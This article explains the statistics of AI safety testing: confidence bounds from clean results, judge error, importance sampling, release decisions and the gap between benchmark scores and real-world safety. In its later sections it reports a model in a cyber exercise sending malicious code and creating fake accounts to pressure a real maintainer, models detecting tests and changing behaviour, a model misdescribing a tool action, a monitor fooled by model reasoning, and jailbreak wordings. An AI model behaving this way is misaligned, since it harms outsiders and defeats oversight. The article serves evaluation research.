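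A red-team campaign in which an expert sends 100 messages, adjusting each in light of the last reply, counts as one trial because the messages depend on one another. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared information. Using the exact form of the rule of three, five failed campaigns show only that the campaign's success rate against this system is probably below 45%. Treating their 500 messages as independent trials would give a bound of 0.6%. Five failures can still be strong evidence if a control has shown that the campaign nearly always succeeds against unsafe systems.

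### When the assumptions fail

All these formulas assume independent trials, but benchmark prompts often come from a few templates. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the design effect would reduce the effective sample size to about 153 and raise the upper bound from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

Failures can also depend on small details of a prompt. For *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. On a problem about coloured juggling balls, 82% of the failures by the open model gpt-oss-20b came from versions containing the fraction 2/7. A random sample of versions would still give a valid bound on the overall failure rate, but a hand-picked set that omitted 2/7 could make the model look several times more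 reliable than it is.

It also matters whether the trials are prompts or answers. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per answer, which is closer to what users experience.

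Asking each question once can miss harmful answers that a model gives only occasionally. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several small open models on 313 harmful requests. With a single answer per request and the randomness switched off, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. Most of the requests that had looked safe in the single-answer test therefore had a small but real chance of a harmful answer.

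A clean result also depends on the scorer's accuracy. If the scorer catches only half of all harmful answers, the upper bound doubles, so 520 answers with none flagged are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.15%. False alarms make clean results rarer. If a scorer wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, a perfectly safe system would get a clean result on 520 prompts only about one time in 200. A scorer that regularly produces clean results must therefore raise very few false alarms, and evaluators should check that it is not too lenient.

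Williams and colleagues allowed for imperfect detection when they searched about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. The rule of three would have given a bound of 0.0004%, but they claimed only to rule out behaviours more frequent than 0.0029%, or about one in 35,000. Their bound was higher because they assumed that the audit needed at least ten examples to recognise a new type, and they allowed for up to ten types. They also assumed that the audit would never miss a type with ten or more examples. The evidence for this last assumption is thin because it comes from one known case, in which an earlier model used its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The audit would have caught that case.

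### Measuring failures too rare to sample

Kaur's limit applies to tests that use a fixed set of prompts and record only whether each answer is harmful. *Importance sampling* can measure lower failure rates by deliberately producing more failures and then correcting for the excess. If a type of question makes up 0.1% of normal use but 50% of the test, each failure on it counts as 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 of a failure.

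An evaluator who samples at random needs about 10 million trials to estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. Kim, Gu and colleagues reduced the number of model runs by a factor of up to 156 on one mathematics problem by learning which versions of the problem caused failures and sampling those more often. They left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures for a reliable estimate, so the method has been tested least where failures are rarest.

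Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activity, rather than the prompts, to make harmful answers more likely, then weighted each answer by how probable it would have been from the original model. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answers. The method requires access to the model's internals, and each estimate applies to a single request. The researchers also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude.

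In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the probability that each prompt would produce a harmful response to forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. They could do this because the highest probability in a set of prompts grows predictably as the set gets larger. A test that records only passes and failures discards these probabilities.

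*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) tests models that outsiders can reach only through prompts and replies. The method generates prompts from a known probability distribution and moves step by step towards those that cause worse behaviour. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to estimate the probability of extremely long answers. The prompts were artificial strings of word fragments, so the results can be used to compare models but not to estimate rates in real use. Ordinary red teaming also moves towards prompts that cause failures, but it doesn't record how likely those prompts were to begin with, so it can show that a failure exists but not how rare it is.

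## How should a noisy score change a decision?

If a system passes all 520 prompts in a test, the odds that it is unsafe can fall by a factor of almost 14 or barely change, depending on how often an unsafe system would fail. To decide whether to release the system, a developer also has to judge how likely it seemed before the test that the system was unsafe, and how bad it would be to release an unsafe system or hold back a safe one.

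### Weighing two mistakes

The *loss ratio* is the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of holding back an acceptable one. Kaur uses it in a rule that picks the action with the lower expected loss, which is the cost of a mistake multiplied by its probability. Releasing is better when

P(unsafe) × cost of an unsafe release < P(acceptable) × cost of a needless delay

Rearranged, this becomes

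odds that the system is unsafe < 1 / loss ratio

The odds are P(unsafe) divided by P(acceptable). With a loss ratio of 100, they must be below 0.01, which corresponds to a probability of just under 1%. A test result multiplies the prior odds by its likelihood ratio, so the developer can calculate beforehand how low that ratio must be:

required likelihood ratio = 1 / (loss ratio × prior odds)

Suppose a developer sees a 10% chance that a new system is unsafe and sets the loss ratio at 100. The prior odds are 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.111, and the required ratio is 1 / (100 × 0.111) = 0.09. The system then answers 520 independent prompts, and the judge finds no failures. What the developer should do depends on what "unsafe" means and how good the judge is:

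| Unsafe system's failure rate | Likelihood ratio | Odds after the test | Expected loss if released | Expected loss if held | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.073 | 0.008 | 0.80 | 0.99 | Release |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 0.086 | 7.9 | 0.92 | Hold |
| 1%, but the judge misses half the failures | 0.27 | 0.030 | 2.9 | 0.97 | Hold |

*An acceptable system fails half as often as an unsafe one. Losses are in units of one needless delay.*

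The decision to release is narrow. Reaching the required ratio takes 478 clean prompts in the first case, 4,813 in the second and 960 in the third.

A real judge can miss about half the failures. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested one judging pipeline on AI-written clinical notes, and it flagged 45 of the 87 notes that were missing important facts. It also flagged 22% of the notes with no known omission. The judge in the example is better in that respect because it raises no false alarms.

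Conventional significance tests don't account for the losses a wrong decision would cause. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, notes that medical trials usually allow a 5% chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment and a 10% to 20% chance of wrongly rejecting one. The theory of testing doesn't justify these figures, and they stay the same whether a mistake would harm patients a little or a lot.

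### Testing further

Developers who are unsure can also run more tests. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the *value of information* as the amount by which a test would reduce the expected loss if the developer made the best use of its result. A test is worth running if this value exceeds the test's cost.

Before any testing, the developer in the example would hold the system back, with an expected loss of 0.90, since there is a 90% chance that the delay is needless. No test can be worth more than that. The 520-prompt test for a 1% failure rate is worth far less. The developer would release only after a clean result, because even one failure would leave the odds at 0.016. An acceptable system gets a clean result 7.4% of the time and an unsafe one 0.54% of the time, so

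value = 0.9 × 0.074 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.0054 × 100 = 0.013

The first term is the needless delay that the test avoids, and the second is the added risk of an unsafe release. If a needless delay costs $1 million, the test is worth about $13,000. With 5,000 prompts, the same rule would allow a release after up to 32 failures. An acceptable system would pass 93% of the time and an unsafe one 0.4% of the time, which raises the test's value to 0.79, or $790,000. A test barely long enough for a perfect result to justify release is therefore a poor investment, because even acceptable systems rarely produce a perfect result.

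These figures depend on the prior, but *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) offers a method that doesn't need one. In its setup, a planner can adopt a policy, reject it or pay for a second study. The *A-value* is the break-even cost of that study, and it depends only on the estimated effect, its standard error and the precision of the second study. Less certain results have higher A-values. If two results have the same p-value, the one from the less precise study has the higher A-value because the effects still in doubt are larger.

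Epanomeritakis and Viviano applied the method to 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout for each. The median break-even cost of a follow-up study was about $3,500, but the mean was $310,000 because a few programmes had large and uncertain effects. A $500,000 follow-up study would be worthwhile for only three programmes. They also show that the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors is strict. If the second study were as precise as the first, that threshold would be right only if the second study cost 0.15% of a standard error, in the same units as the policy's benefits.

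### What more prompts cannot fix

The A-value assumes that neither study has a systematic error. As Manski notes, only better data can reduce such errors.

Even a small doubt about the judge can change the decision. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the judge cannot recognise the relevant kind of failure. In the case with a 1% failure rate, the likelihood ratio of 520 clean prompts rises from 0.073 to 0.18 and the odds from 0.008 to 0.02, so the developer should now hold the system back. More clean prompts would not help, because no number of them brings the ratio down to 0.09. After 1,000, the ratio would be 0.61, because even an acceptable system should have failed about five times by then, and a judge that cannot recognise the failure would be the likelier explanation for the clean result. The developer would do better to give the judge some known failures and see whether it catches them.

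*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automated check on an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The check passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. It reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. A judge model also scored the conversations and often noted suspected bugs, but nobody had connected its scores to the check.

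If the judge's errors are merely frequent, people can measure them on a labelled sample and adjust the pass mark. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this for a test that certifies a model only if its failure rate is below a chosen tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 5%, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good answers. It would flag 9.25% of answers from a model exactly at the tolerance. If the judge's error rates are estimated from 200 failures and 200 good answers, and the developer accepts a 5% chance of certifying a model at the tolerance, the paper's formula sets the pass mark at 6.79% of answers flagged when 10,000 are judged. Judging unlimited answers would raise it only to 6.84%, so further money is better spent on the labelled sample, as with Lee and colleagues' correction.

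### When the same score calls for different actions

Even a precise and unbiased score may not be enough to make a decision if it measures something other than what the decision depends on. Two medical assistants could both average 0.5 on a benchmark while one misses emergencies far more often. Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, test for this problem by grouping all candidates that have the same benchmark results and checking whether the same action is right for every candidate in a group. If it is, the benchmark settles the decision for that group. If it isn't, no new statistic calculated from the same results can settle it, and the evaluator has to measure something else.

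Mansouri and Arai tried the test on data from chemistry and materials science, not on AI safety benchmarks. In one replay, the benchmark result was a material's predicted formation energy, and the right action depended on its band gap, an electronic property. Choosing the action that was most often right for materials with similar predictions led to the wrong decision 20.3% of the time. The alternative was to act immediately only if the same action was right for all the similar materials, and otherwise to measure the band gap first. With this policy, the error rate was 0.128%. In a replay with toxicity tests on chemical compounds, the error rate fell from 1.19% to 0.027%.

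Most of this improvement came from measuring the property directly. The cautious policy decided only 2.5% of materials and 0.7% of compounds from the benchmark results and sent all the others for measurement. Whether that is worthwhile depends on its price:

break-even cost of one measurement = errors avoided / number of extra measurements

For the materials, a measurement was worthwhile if it cost less than 20.7% as much as a wrong decision. For the compounds, the limit was 1.18%, because the simple policy already made few errors.

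In the replays, the model that predicted formation energies most accurately never performed best under the cautious policy. For AI systems, the corresponding step would be to find systems with similar rubric scores, directly measure what the decision depends on, such as missed emergencies, and check whether the systems still deserve the same treatment. We can't use the size of the gains in chemistry to predict the gains for AI, but the reasoning about mixed groups applies to any benchmark.

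### Choosing between two systems

A hospital that must pick one of two AI assistants should take the one with the higher score, however small the lead, if the two cost the same and a point of quality lost matters as much as a point gained. Statisticians call this the *empirical success rule*. Waiting for a statistically significant lead would not protect the hospital from a mistake. *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs* (2020) compared the rule with hypothesis tests for choosing treatments and found that it came much closer to the best achievable results.

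When scores nearly tie, the choice makes little difference to quality, so cost or speed can decide it. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes the common rule of buying the cheapest model whose score is within a set tolerance of the best. In *RehearsalBench* (2026), a test of AI systems' plans for changing a company, OpenAI's Astra improved results by 6.8% and cost $14.00 a run, while OpenAI's Sol improved them by 6.5% and cost $2.47. Sol is the better buy unless the extra 0.3 percentage points are worth $11.53 a run.

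Khosravi and Huo also ask whether a choice is *settled*, meaning that it stays the same for every set of true scores consistent with the evidence. To check, they lower the chosen system's score by the largest possible scoring error, keep its rivals' scores at their highest plausible values, and see whether it still wins. Suppose A scores 0.62 and B scores 0.59. If the scorer may overrate either system by up to 0.02, A still leads by 0.60 to 0.59 in the worst case, so the choice is settled. If the error may be as large as 0.04, A's true score could be 0.58, which is below B's 0.59, so the choice is not settled.

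Real scoring errors can be much larger. On a log of video recommendations, Khosravi and Huo compared clicks, the recorded score, with likes, the outcome of interest. The part of the error that differed between options was typically 0.128. With an error of that size, only one of the 210 model choices they simulated was settled. Scoring a fresh random sample of requests did not help, because the same scorer would make the same errors. On 150 paid software tasks, choosing models by their measured quality earned about $1,000 more than using the single best model for every task. Perfect knowledge of how each model would do on each task would have earned another $35,000, which is an upper limit on what better information could be worth, because nobody could have such knowledge in practice.

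The hospital should require a safety margin when one mistake is much worse than the other, as when it replaces an assistant with a long safe record. If it had no prior reason to favour either system, and the test's error is normally distributed, the required lead depends on how heavily it weighs a point of safety lost against a point gained:

| Weight of a point lost, relative to a point gained | Required lead in standard errors |
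|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1.7 |
| 210 | 1.96 |

The usual significance threshold therefore suits a hospital that considers losses about 210 times as important as gains. That may be reasonable for fatal errors but hardly for writing style. The margin also has to cover any scoring error that might favour the new system. Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5, as a judge, added 4.6 points to its own HealthBench score. If GPT-5 were both a candidate and the judge, a lead smaller than that would be little evidence that it was the better system.

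### Thresholds fixed in advance

A decision rule protects against wishful thinking only if the developer chooses it before seeing the results. In the worked example with a 1% failure rate, the rule is to release after zero failures in 520 prompts. Suppose the system fails once, and the developer persuades itself that the prompt was unfair. If the developer would excuse any single failure this way, the chance of releasing an unsafe system rises from 0.5% to 3.4%.

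Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, recommend starting with the decision and working back to the test. Evaluators first establish who will use the result and for what, then describe the threat, identify the abilities that would make it possible and set the level at which each ability becomes dangerous. That level should be easy to measure and clearly connected to the threat, and experts should be able to agree on whether a system has reached it. Disagreement is much less harmful during test design than when a release depends on the answer. Kaur adds that developers should register in advance the categories of harm, the failure rates the test can detect and the decision criteria.

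Several developers' safety policies contain such rules as *if-then commitments*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a promise to add security and monitoring if a model can help novices make weapons. A threshold can only trigger action for the risks it covers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which crossed a cybersecurity threshold and received extra safeguards, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which did better on the same simulated attack but had no such threshold. Developers can also change their own rules, and *Silent Revision* (2026) tracks unannounced changes. A public threshold with a record of every revision makes it harder for a developer to change the threshold after a bad result.

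A developer who has committed to a threshold should still respond to problems the test reveals. If the judge turns out to be faulty, the developer should discard the result and repeat the test with the same threshold, whichever decision the result favoured.

### If the prior and the losses are guesses

Nobody can look up the probability that a new system is unsafe, and people disagree about how bad a harmful release would be. This is a serious problem because a developer could choose these numbers to get the desired answer. For example, if releasing an unsafe system is counted as 100 times as bad as withholding a safe one, a developer who starts with a probability below 0.99% that the system is unsafe could justify releasing it without running a test.

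A fixed pass mark still depends on these judgements, and stating them as numbers at least lets others dispute them. A developer who releases after 520 clean prompts, with a loss ratio of 100 and a 1% failure rate in mind, is acting as if the prior were no higher than 12%. Manski quotes the philosopher Carl Hempel, who argued in 1965 that rules for accepting a hypothesis have no clear meaning until someone assigns values to the possible outcomes.

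The best reply is a *sensitivity analysis*, which shows how far the inputs can change before the decision does. For the worked case, the table gives the highest prior probability of an unsafe system at which the rule still allows release:

| Loss ratio | No test | 0.1% failure rate | 1%, judge misses half | 1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 11.5% | 27% | 58% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 3.6% | 12% |
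| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0.37% | 1.4% |

*All columns except "No test" assume 520 clean prompts.*

With a loss ratio of 100, the decision to hold in the 0.1% case is robust. Reversing it would take a prior below 1.3%, and that limit is barely higher than the 1.0% that applies without any test. The decision to release in the 1% case is fragile. A prior of 13%, a loss ratio of 125, or a little overlap between the prompts would reverse it. Overlap matters because release requires an effective sample size of at least 478. If the prompts came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, as in the earlier AdvBench example, the effective size would be 153 and the odds would fall only to 0.05.

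People who disagree about the numbers may still agree on the decision. Suppose estimates of the prior run from 3% to 10% and everyone accepts a loss ratio of 100. In the 0.1% case they should all hold, and in the 1% case with a good judge they should all release. If the judge misses half the failures, those who estimate 3% should release and those who estimate 10% should hold, so it is worth learning more about the prior or paying for a better judge.

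### If no prior can be defended

For a new kind of system or threat, assessors may have no basis for even a range such as 3% to 10%. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, a method from software reliability, they state only what they can justify, then use whichever prior fits those statements and gives the least favourable result. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applied the method to autonomous vehicles, and *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) develops it further. In the 1% case, an assessor who can justify only "at most 15%" should hold, because the odds could still be as high as 0.013.

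*Minimax regret* needs no prior. The regret of an action is how much worse its outcome is than the best action's would have been, and the developer picks the policy whose largest expected regret is smallest. Never releasing has a maximum regret of 1, which occurs when the system is acceptable. In the 1% case, releasing only after 520 clean prompts does slightly better. Its expected regret is 100 × 0.0054 = 0.54 if the system is unsafe and 0.93 if it is acceptable, so the maximum is 0.93. In the 0.1% case, an unsafe system would pass 59% of the time, for an expected regret of 59. With the judge that misses half the failures, the expected regret would be 7.4. Never releasing is much better in both cases. These decisions match those from the 10% prior, although the developer still has to choose a loss ratio.

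A stricter rule, *maximin*, compares options only by their worst outcomes. It would never allow a release, because every real test lets some unsafe systems through. Epanomeritakis and Viviano reject maximin for a similar reason. In their setting, it never approves a policy, however good the evidence.

The argument for precaution is strongest when the main worry is a harm that nobody has thought to test for. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) represents such harms by a residual category with its own weight. The safe option is better if that weight, multiplied by the extra loss from an unforeseen harm, exceeds the riskier option's advantage in the foreseen cases. After the clean test in the 1% case, releasing has an advantage of only 0.99 − 0.80 = 0.19. If an unforeseen harm would also be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, a weight of about 0.2% would justify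 holding the system back. If both kinds of harm were only 10 times as bad as a needless delay, the advantage would be 0.91 and the weight would have to exceed about 9%.

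## Why is a good score not enough to show that a system is safe?

The calculations so far show how much a good result should change a decision when the test measures the right thing. To get from "scored well" to "safe in use", a developer or buyer has to accept four premises:

1. The benchmark measures safety, and not some other quality that raises the score.
2. The test prompts resemble the requests that the system will get in use.
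3. The model behaves in use as it does in the test.
4. The tools, people and procedures around the model add no danger of their own.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. If each has a 90% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If one is false, the system may still be safe, but its score is a poor reason to think so.

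### Does the benchmark measure safety?

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. More capable models do better on many kinds of test, so some of the gain may come from general ability.

Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how closely safety scores follow ability in *Safetywashing* (2024). They used the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability tests in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum that varied most across the models. This sum captured 70.8% of the variation and served as each model's capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark,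 adjusted so that higher always meant safer.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Replies that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, answer in the text | Answering questions about social groups correctly | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
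| BBQ, answer not in the text | Not falling back on a stereotype | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

Pairs of ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68, so the tests in the first four rows behave much like additional ability tests. Ren and colleagues use the term *safetywashing* for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. They criticise Google DeepMind for presenting its result on the version of BBQ with the answer in the text as a safety result. The more capable models did worse on sycophancy, so general progress alone would have lowered the score.

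These correlations come from models that date from 2024 or earlier and ranged from very small to fairly large, and such a wide range tends to raise correlations. A score that correlates highly with capability can still be relevant to safety. An assistant that knows more medicine should recommend fewer wrong doses, and patients benefit whatever the cause. But a better score is then weak evidence that the model has become less willing to do harm. Later data suggest that refusing harmful requests is less closely tied to capability. Among the models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested, refusal strictness had almost no correlation with truthfulness, which followed capability closely in Ren and colleagues' results.

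A model can also score well because it is too weak to do damage. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* gives the example of GPT-2, which could not have designed a weapon even if it never refused a request. Of the 210 benchmarks the paper reviewed, 170 test known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of attack prompts. Another 33 search for new forms of known risks, five cover problems that researchers have documented but rarely treat as safety issues, and two look for risks that nobody has predicted. Only 72 of the 210 include a statement of the risks they leave out.

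### Do the test prompts resemble real use?

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant gives a dangerous answer whenever a question states a child's weight in pounds. If one in 10,000 test prompts states a child's weight that way, the assistant has a 95% chance of passing a test of 520 prompts. But if one in 20 questions from parents does, the assistant will give dangerous answers to 5% of parents' questions.

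Kaur states the general argument. Let Q be the distribution of test prompts and P the distribution of real requests. A clean result on prompts drawn from Q limits the failure rate under Q. It puts no limit at all on the failure rate under P, because all the failures could be on requests that are very rare in the test and very common in use. To say anything about P, an evaluator needs a *linking assumption*, a claim about how the two distributions are related. A simple one gives

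failure rate in use ≤ *M* × failure rate in the test

where *M* is the largest factor by which any kind of request is more common in use than in the test. If *M* is 3, the upper bound of 0.57% from 520 clean prompts becomes 1.7% for real use. In the hospital example, *M* is 0.05 / 0.0001 = 500, which gives a bound above 100% and therefore no information.

Kaur also compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries that real users had sent to chatbots. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, by counting shared words and by using a neural network to compare meanings. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to 0.19 with one another but about 0.056 with the real queries.

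This result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the queries came from ordinary use and the two benchmarks imitate people who want to cause harm. The benchmark prompts could differ greatly from everyday questions and still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle whether they do, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. Everyday queries also vary so much that few would closely resemble any one set of prompts. By two other measures, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries.

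Even when the prompts within each category are realistic, the categories may occur in the wrong proportions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* suggests multiplying the share of requests that a model does not refuse by how often such requests occur in real conversations. Its example is Claude 3 Haiku, an old model:

| Category | Not refused in the test | Share of real conversations | Not refused per 100,000 conversations |
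|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 901 |

*The last column applies the review's formula. The review prints different figures for the last two rows, which do not follow from it.*

In the test, the share of requests that the model failed to refuse was seven times as high for sexual content as for self-harm. Weighting the results by real use raises the difference to about 800-fold. Developers can use the weighted figures to estimate where most of the unrefused requests will come from, but one reply that encourages suicide may matter more than hundreds of explicit stories. The calculation assumes that real requests in each category are as hard to refuse as the test prompts.

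A system that passes a safety test may still fail in use when requests are worded differently. Kaur distinguishes refusing particular wordings from avoiding the harm itself, and cites published attacks that get past refusals by putting a request in the past tense, another language, a code or a role-play. An evaluator can check for this by rewording the same requests in several ways and reporting how often the verdict changes.

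*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) notes that hand-written prompts can be narrow or unrepresentative, and that models may recognise them as tests. Real conversations avoid some of these problems, and the paper describes them as a complement to hand-written prompts.

### Does the model behave the same outside the test?

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is in a test. OpenAI reported in December 2026 that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that notices may give the answers evaluators want. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests as only one of its methods, alongside audits that search for misbehaviour and monitoring during training and deployment.

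Anthropic checks both a model's words and its internal activity for signs that it recognises it is being tested. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the internal evidence linked this recognition to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, takes these numbers from the company's report and objects that the report hardly estimates how the recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

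Suppose a model passes 520 prompts but recognises the test in 43% of them. If an evaluator discards those answers, 296 remain, and the upper bound on the unsafe rate rises from 0.57% to 1.0%. That would be a modest loss, but this rough calculation assumes that the evaluator detects every case of recognition and that the remaining prompts are otherwise typical, and neither is certain. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum overview, describes an Anthropic model that recognised tests and changed its behaviour without any sign of this in its written reasoning. Prompts that offer a strong temptation to misbehave may also be the easiest to recognise, so the remaining prompts could be the mild ones.

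A test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how AI agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real work. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose made a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misidentified it. Evaluators therefore cannot correct for awareness just by lowering every score, and need to know what purpose the model attributed to the test.

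### What a model answers and what it does

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. During this attack, the model described its targets as simulated "personas". AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

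*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious code went out and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, using another program to simulate the results of its commands so that no real person was at risk.

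Mythos 5 still attacked in all 25 runs when it was given all 16 clarifications about the victim. But when the researchers stopped the task and asked it directly, about four clarifications were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. Adding a section to the summary that said "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 would have scored well on a benchmark that tests whether models recognize such an attack as harmful. Ren and colleagues found a similar divide between ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, and the benchmarks that test conduct. Five other models also attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. But the size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for just three models, including Mythos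 5.

The same researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises, several times each, and recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
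| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

*The reasons come from the models' written reasoning and are only indicative.*

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a perfect score, but it means something different for each. GPT-5.5 stopped mainly because the attack was difficult, so it might go ahead where an attack is easy. Opus 5.5 usually gave the right reason for stopping, but the newer Claude models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 comes from better alignment and how much from this suspicion.

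Another kind of suspicion could raise the attack rate, because a model that concludes that nothing around it is real may attack more freely than it would in actual use. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tools were returning fabricated results, so its attack rate of 32% could be too high.

### What does the surrounding system add?

Mythos 5 could reach a stranger's project only because AISI had connected it to the internet. Without that connection, the model would have been just as willing to attack but no danger to the project's maintainer. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* argues more generally that safety depends on how a system, its users and their circumstances interact. The knowledge that helps a model tutor chemistry students can also help someone cause harm. Most benchmarks test the model alone, but Gringras's results show that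 even the software that splits up a question can change the model's answers.

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes several ways in which a model that passes its tests can become part of an unsafe system. If the model can use tools, a misreading may lead it to alter a record instead of just writing a wrong sentence. If it reads emails or web pages, an attacker can hide instructions in them. The system may save a false statement in one session and treat it as an established fact in another. People can also spread a harmful request over many harmless-looking messages, which a test that uses only single-message prompts will miss. The article synthesizes other research and does not estimate how common these failures are.

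People's trust can cancel out an improvement in the model. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time, and staff check 90% of its answers and catch every error they check. Then 0.1% of answers are dangerous and reach a patient. A better model halves the error rate to 0.5%, but staff grow used to good answers and check only half of them. The hospital is now less safe despite the model's better score, because 0.25% of answers are dangerous and reach a patient. Kasneci and Kasneci call the growing gap between actual and justified reliance "calibration debt".

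Safeguards around a model may fail in the same cases as the model. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in 1% of tasks and a monitoring program stops 95% of these attempts, so harm follows in 0.05% of tasks. If the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, an argument that wrongly justifies an attack may mislead the monitor too. If the monitor then stopped only 20% of attempts, harm would follow in 0.8% of tasks, 16 times as many. Järviniemi and colleagues mention an incident at Anthropic in which the company's monitor would probably have missed the misbehaviour because the model's reasoning would have misled it.

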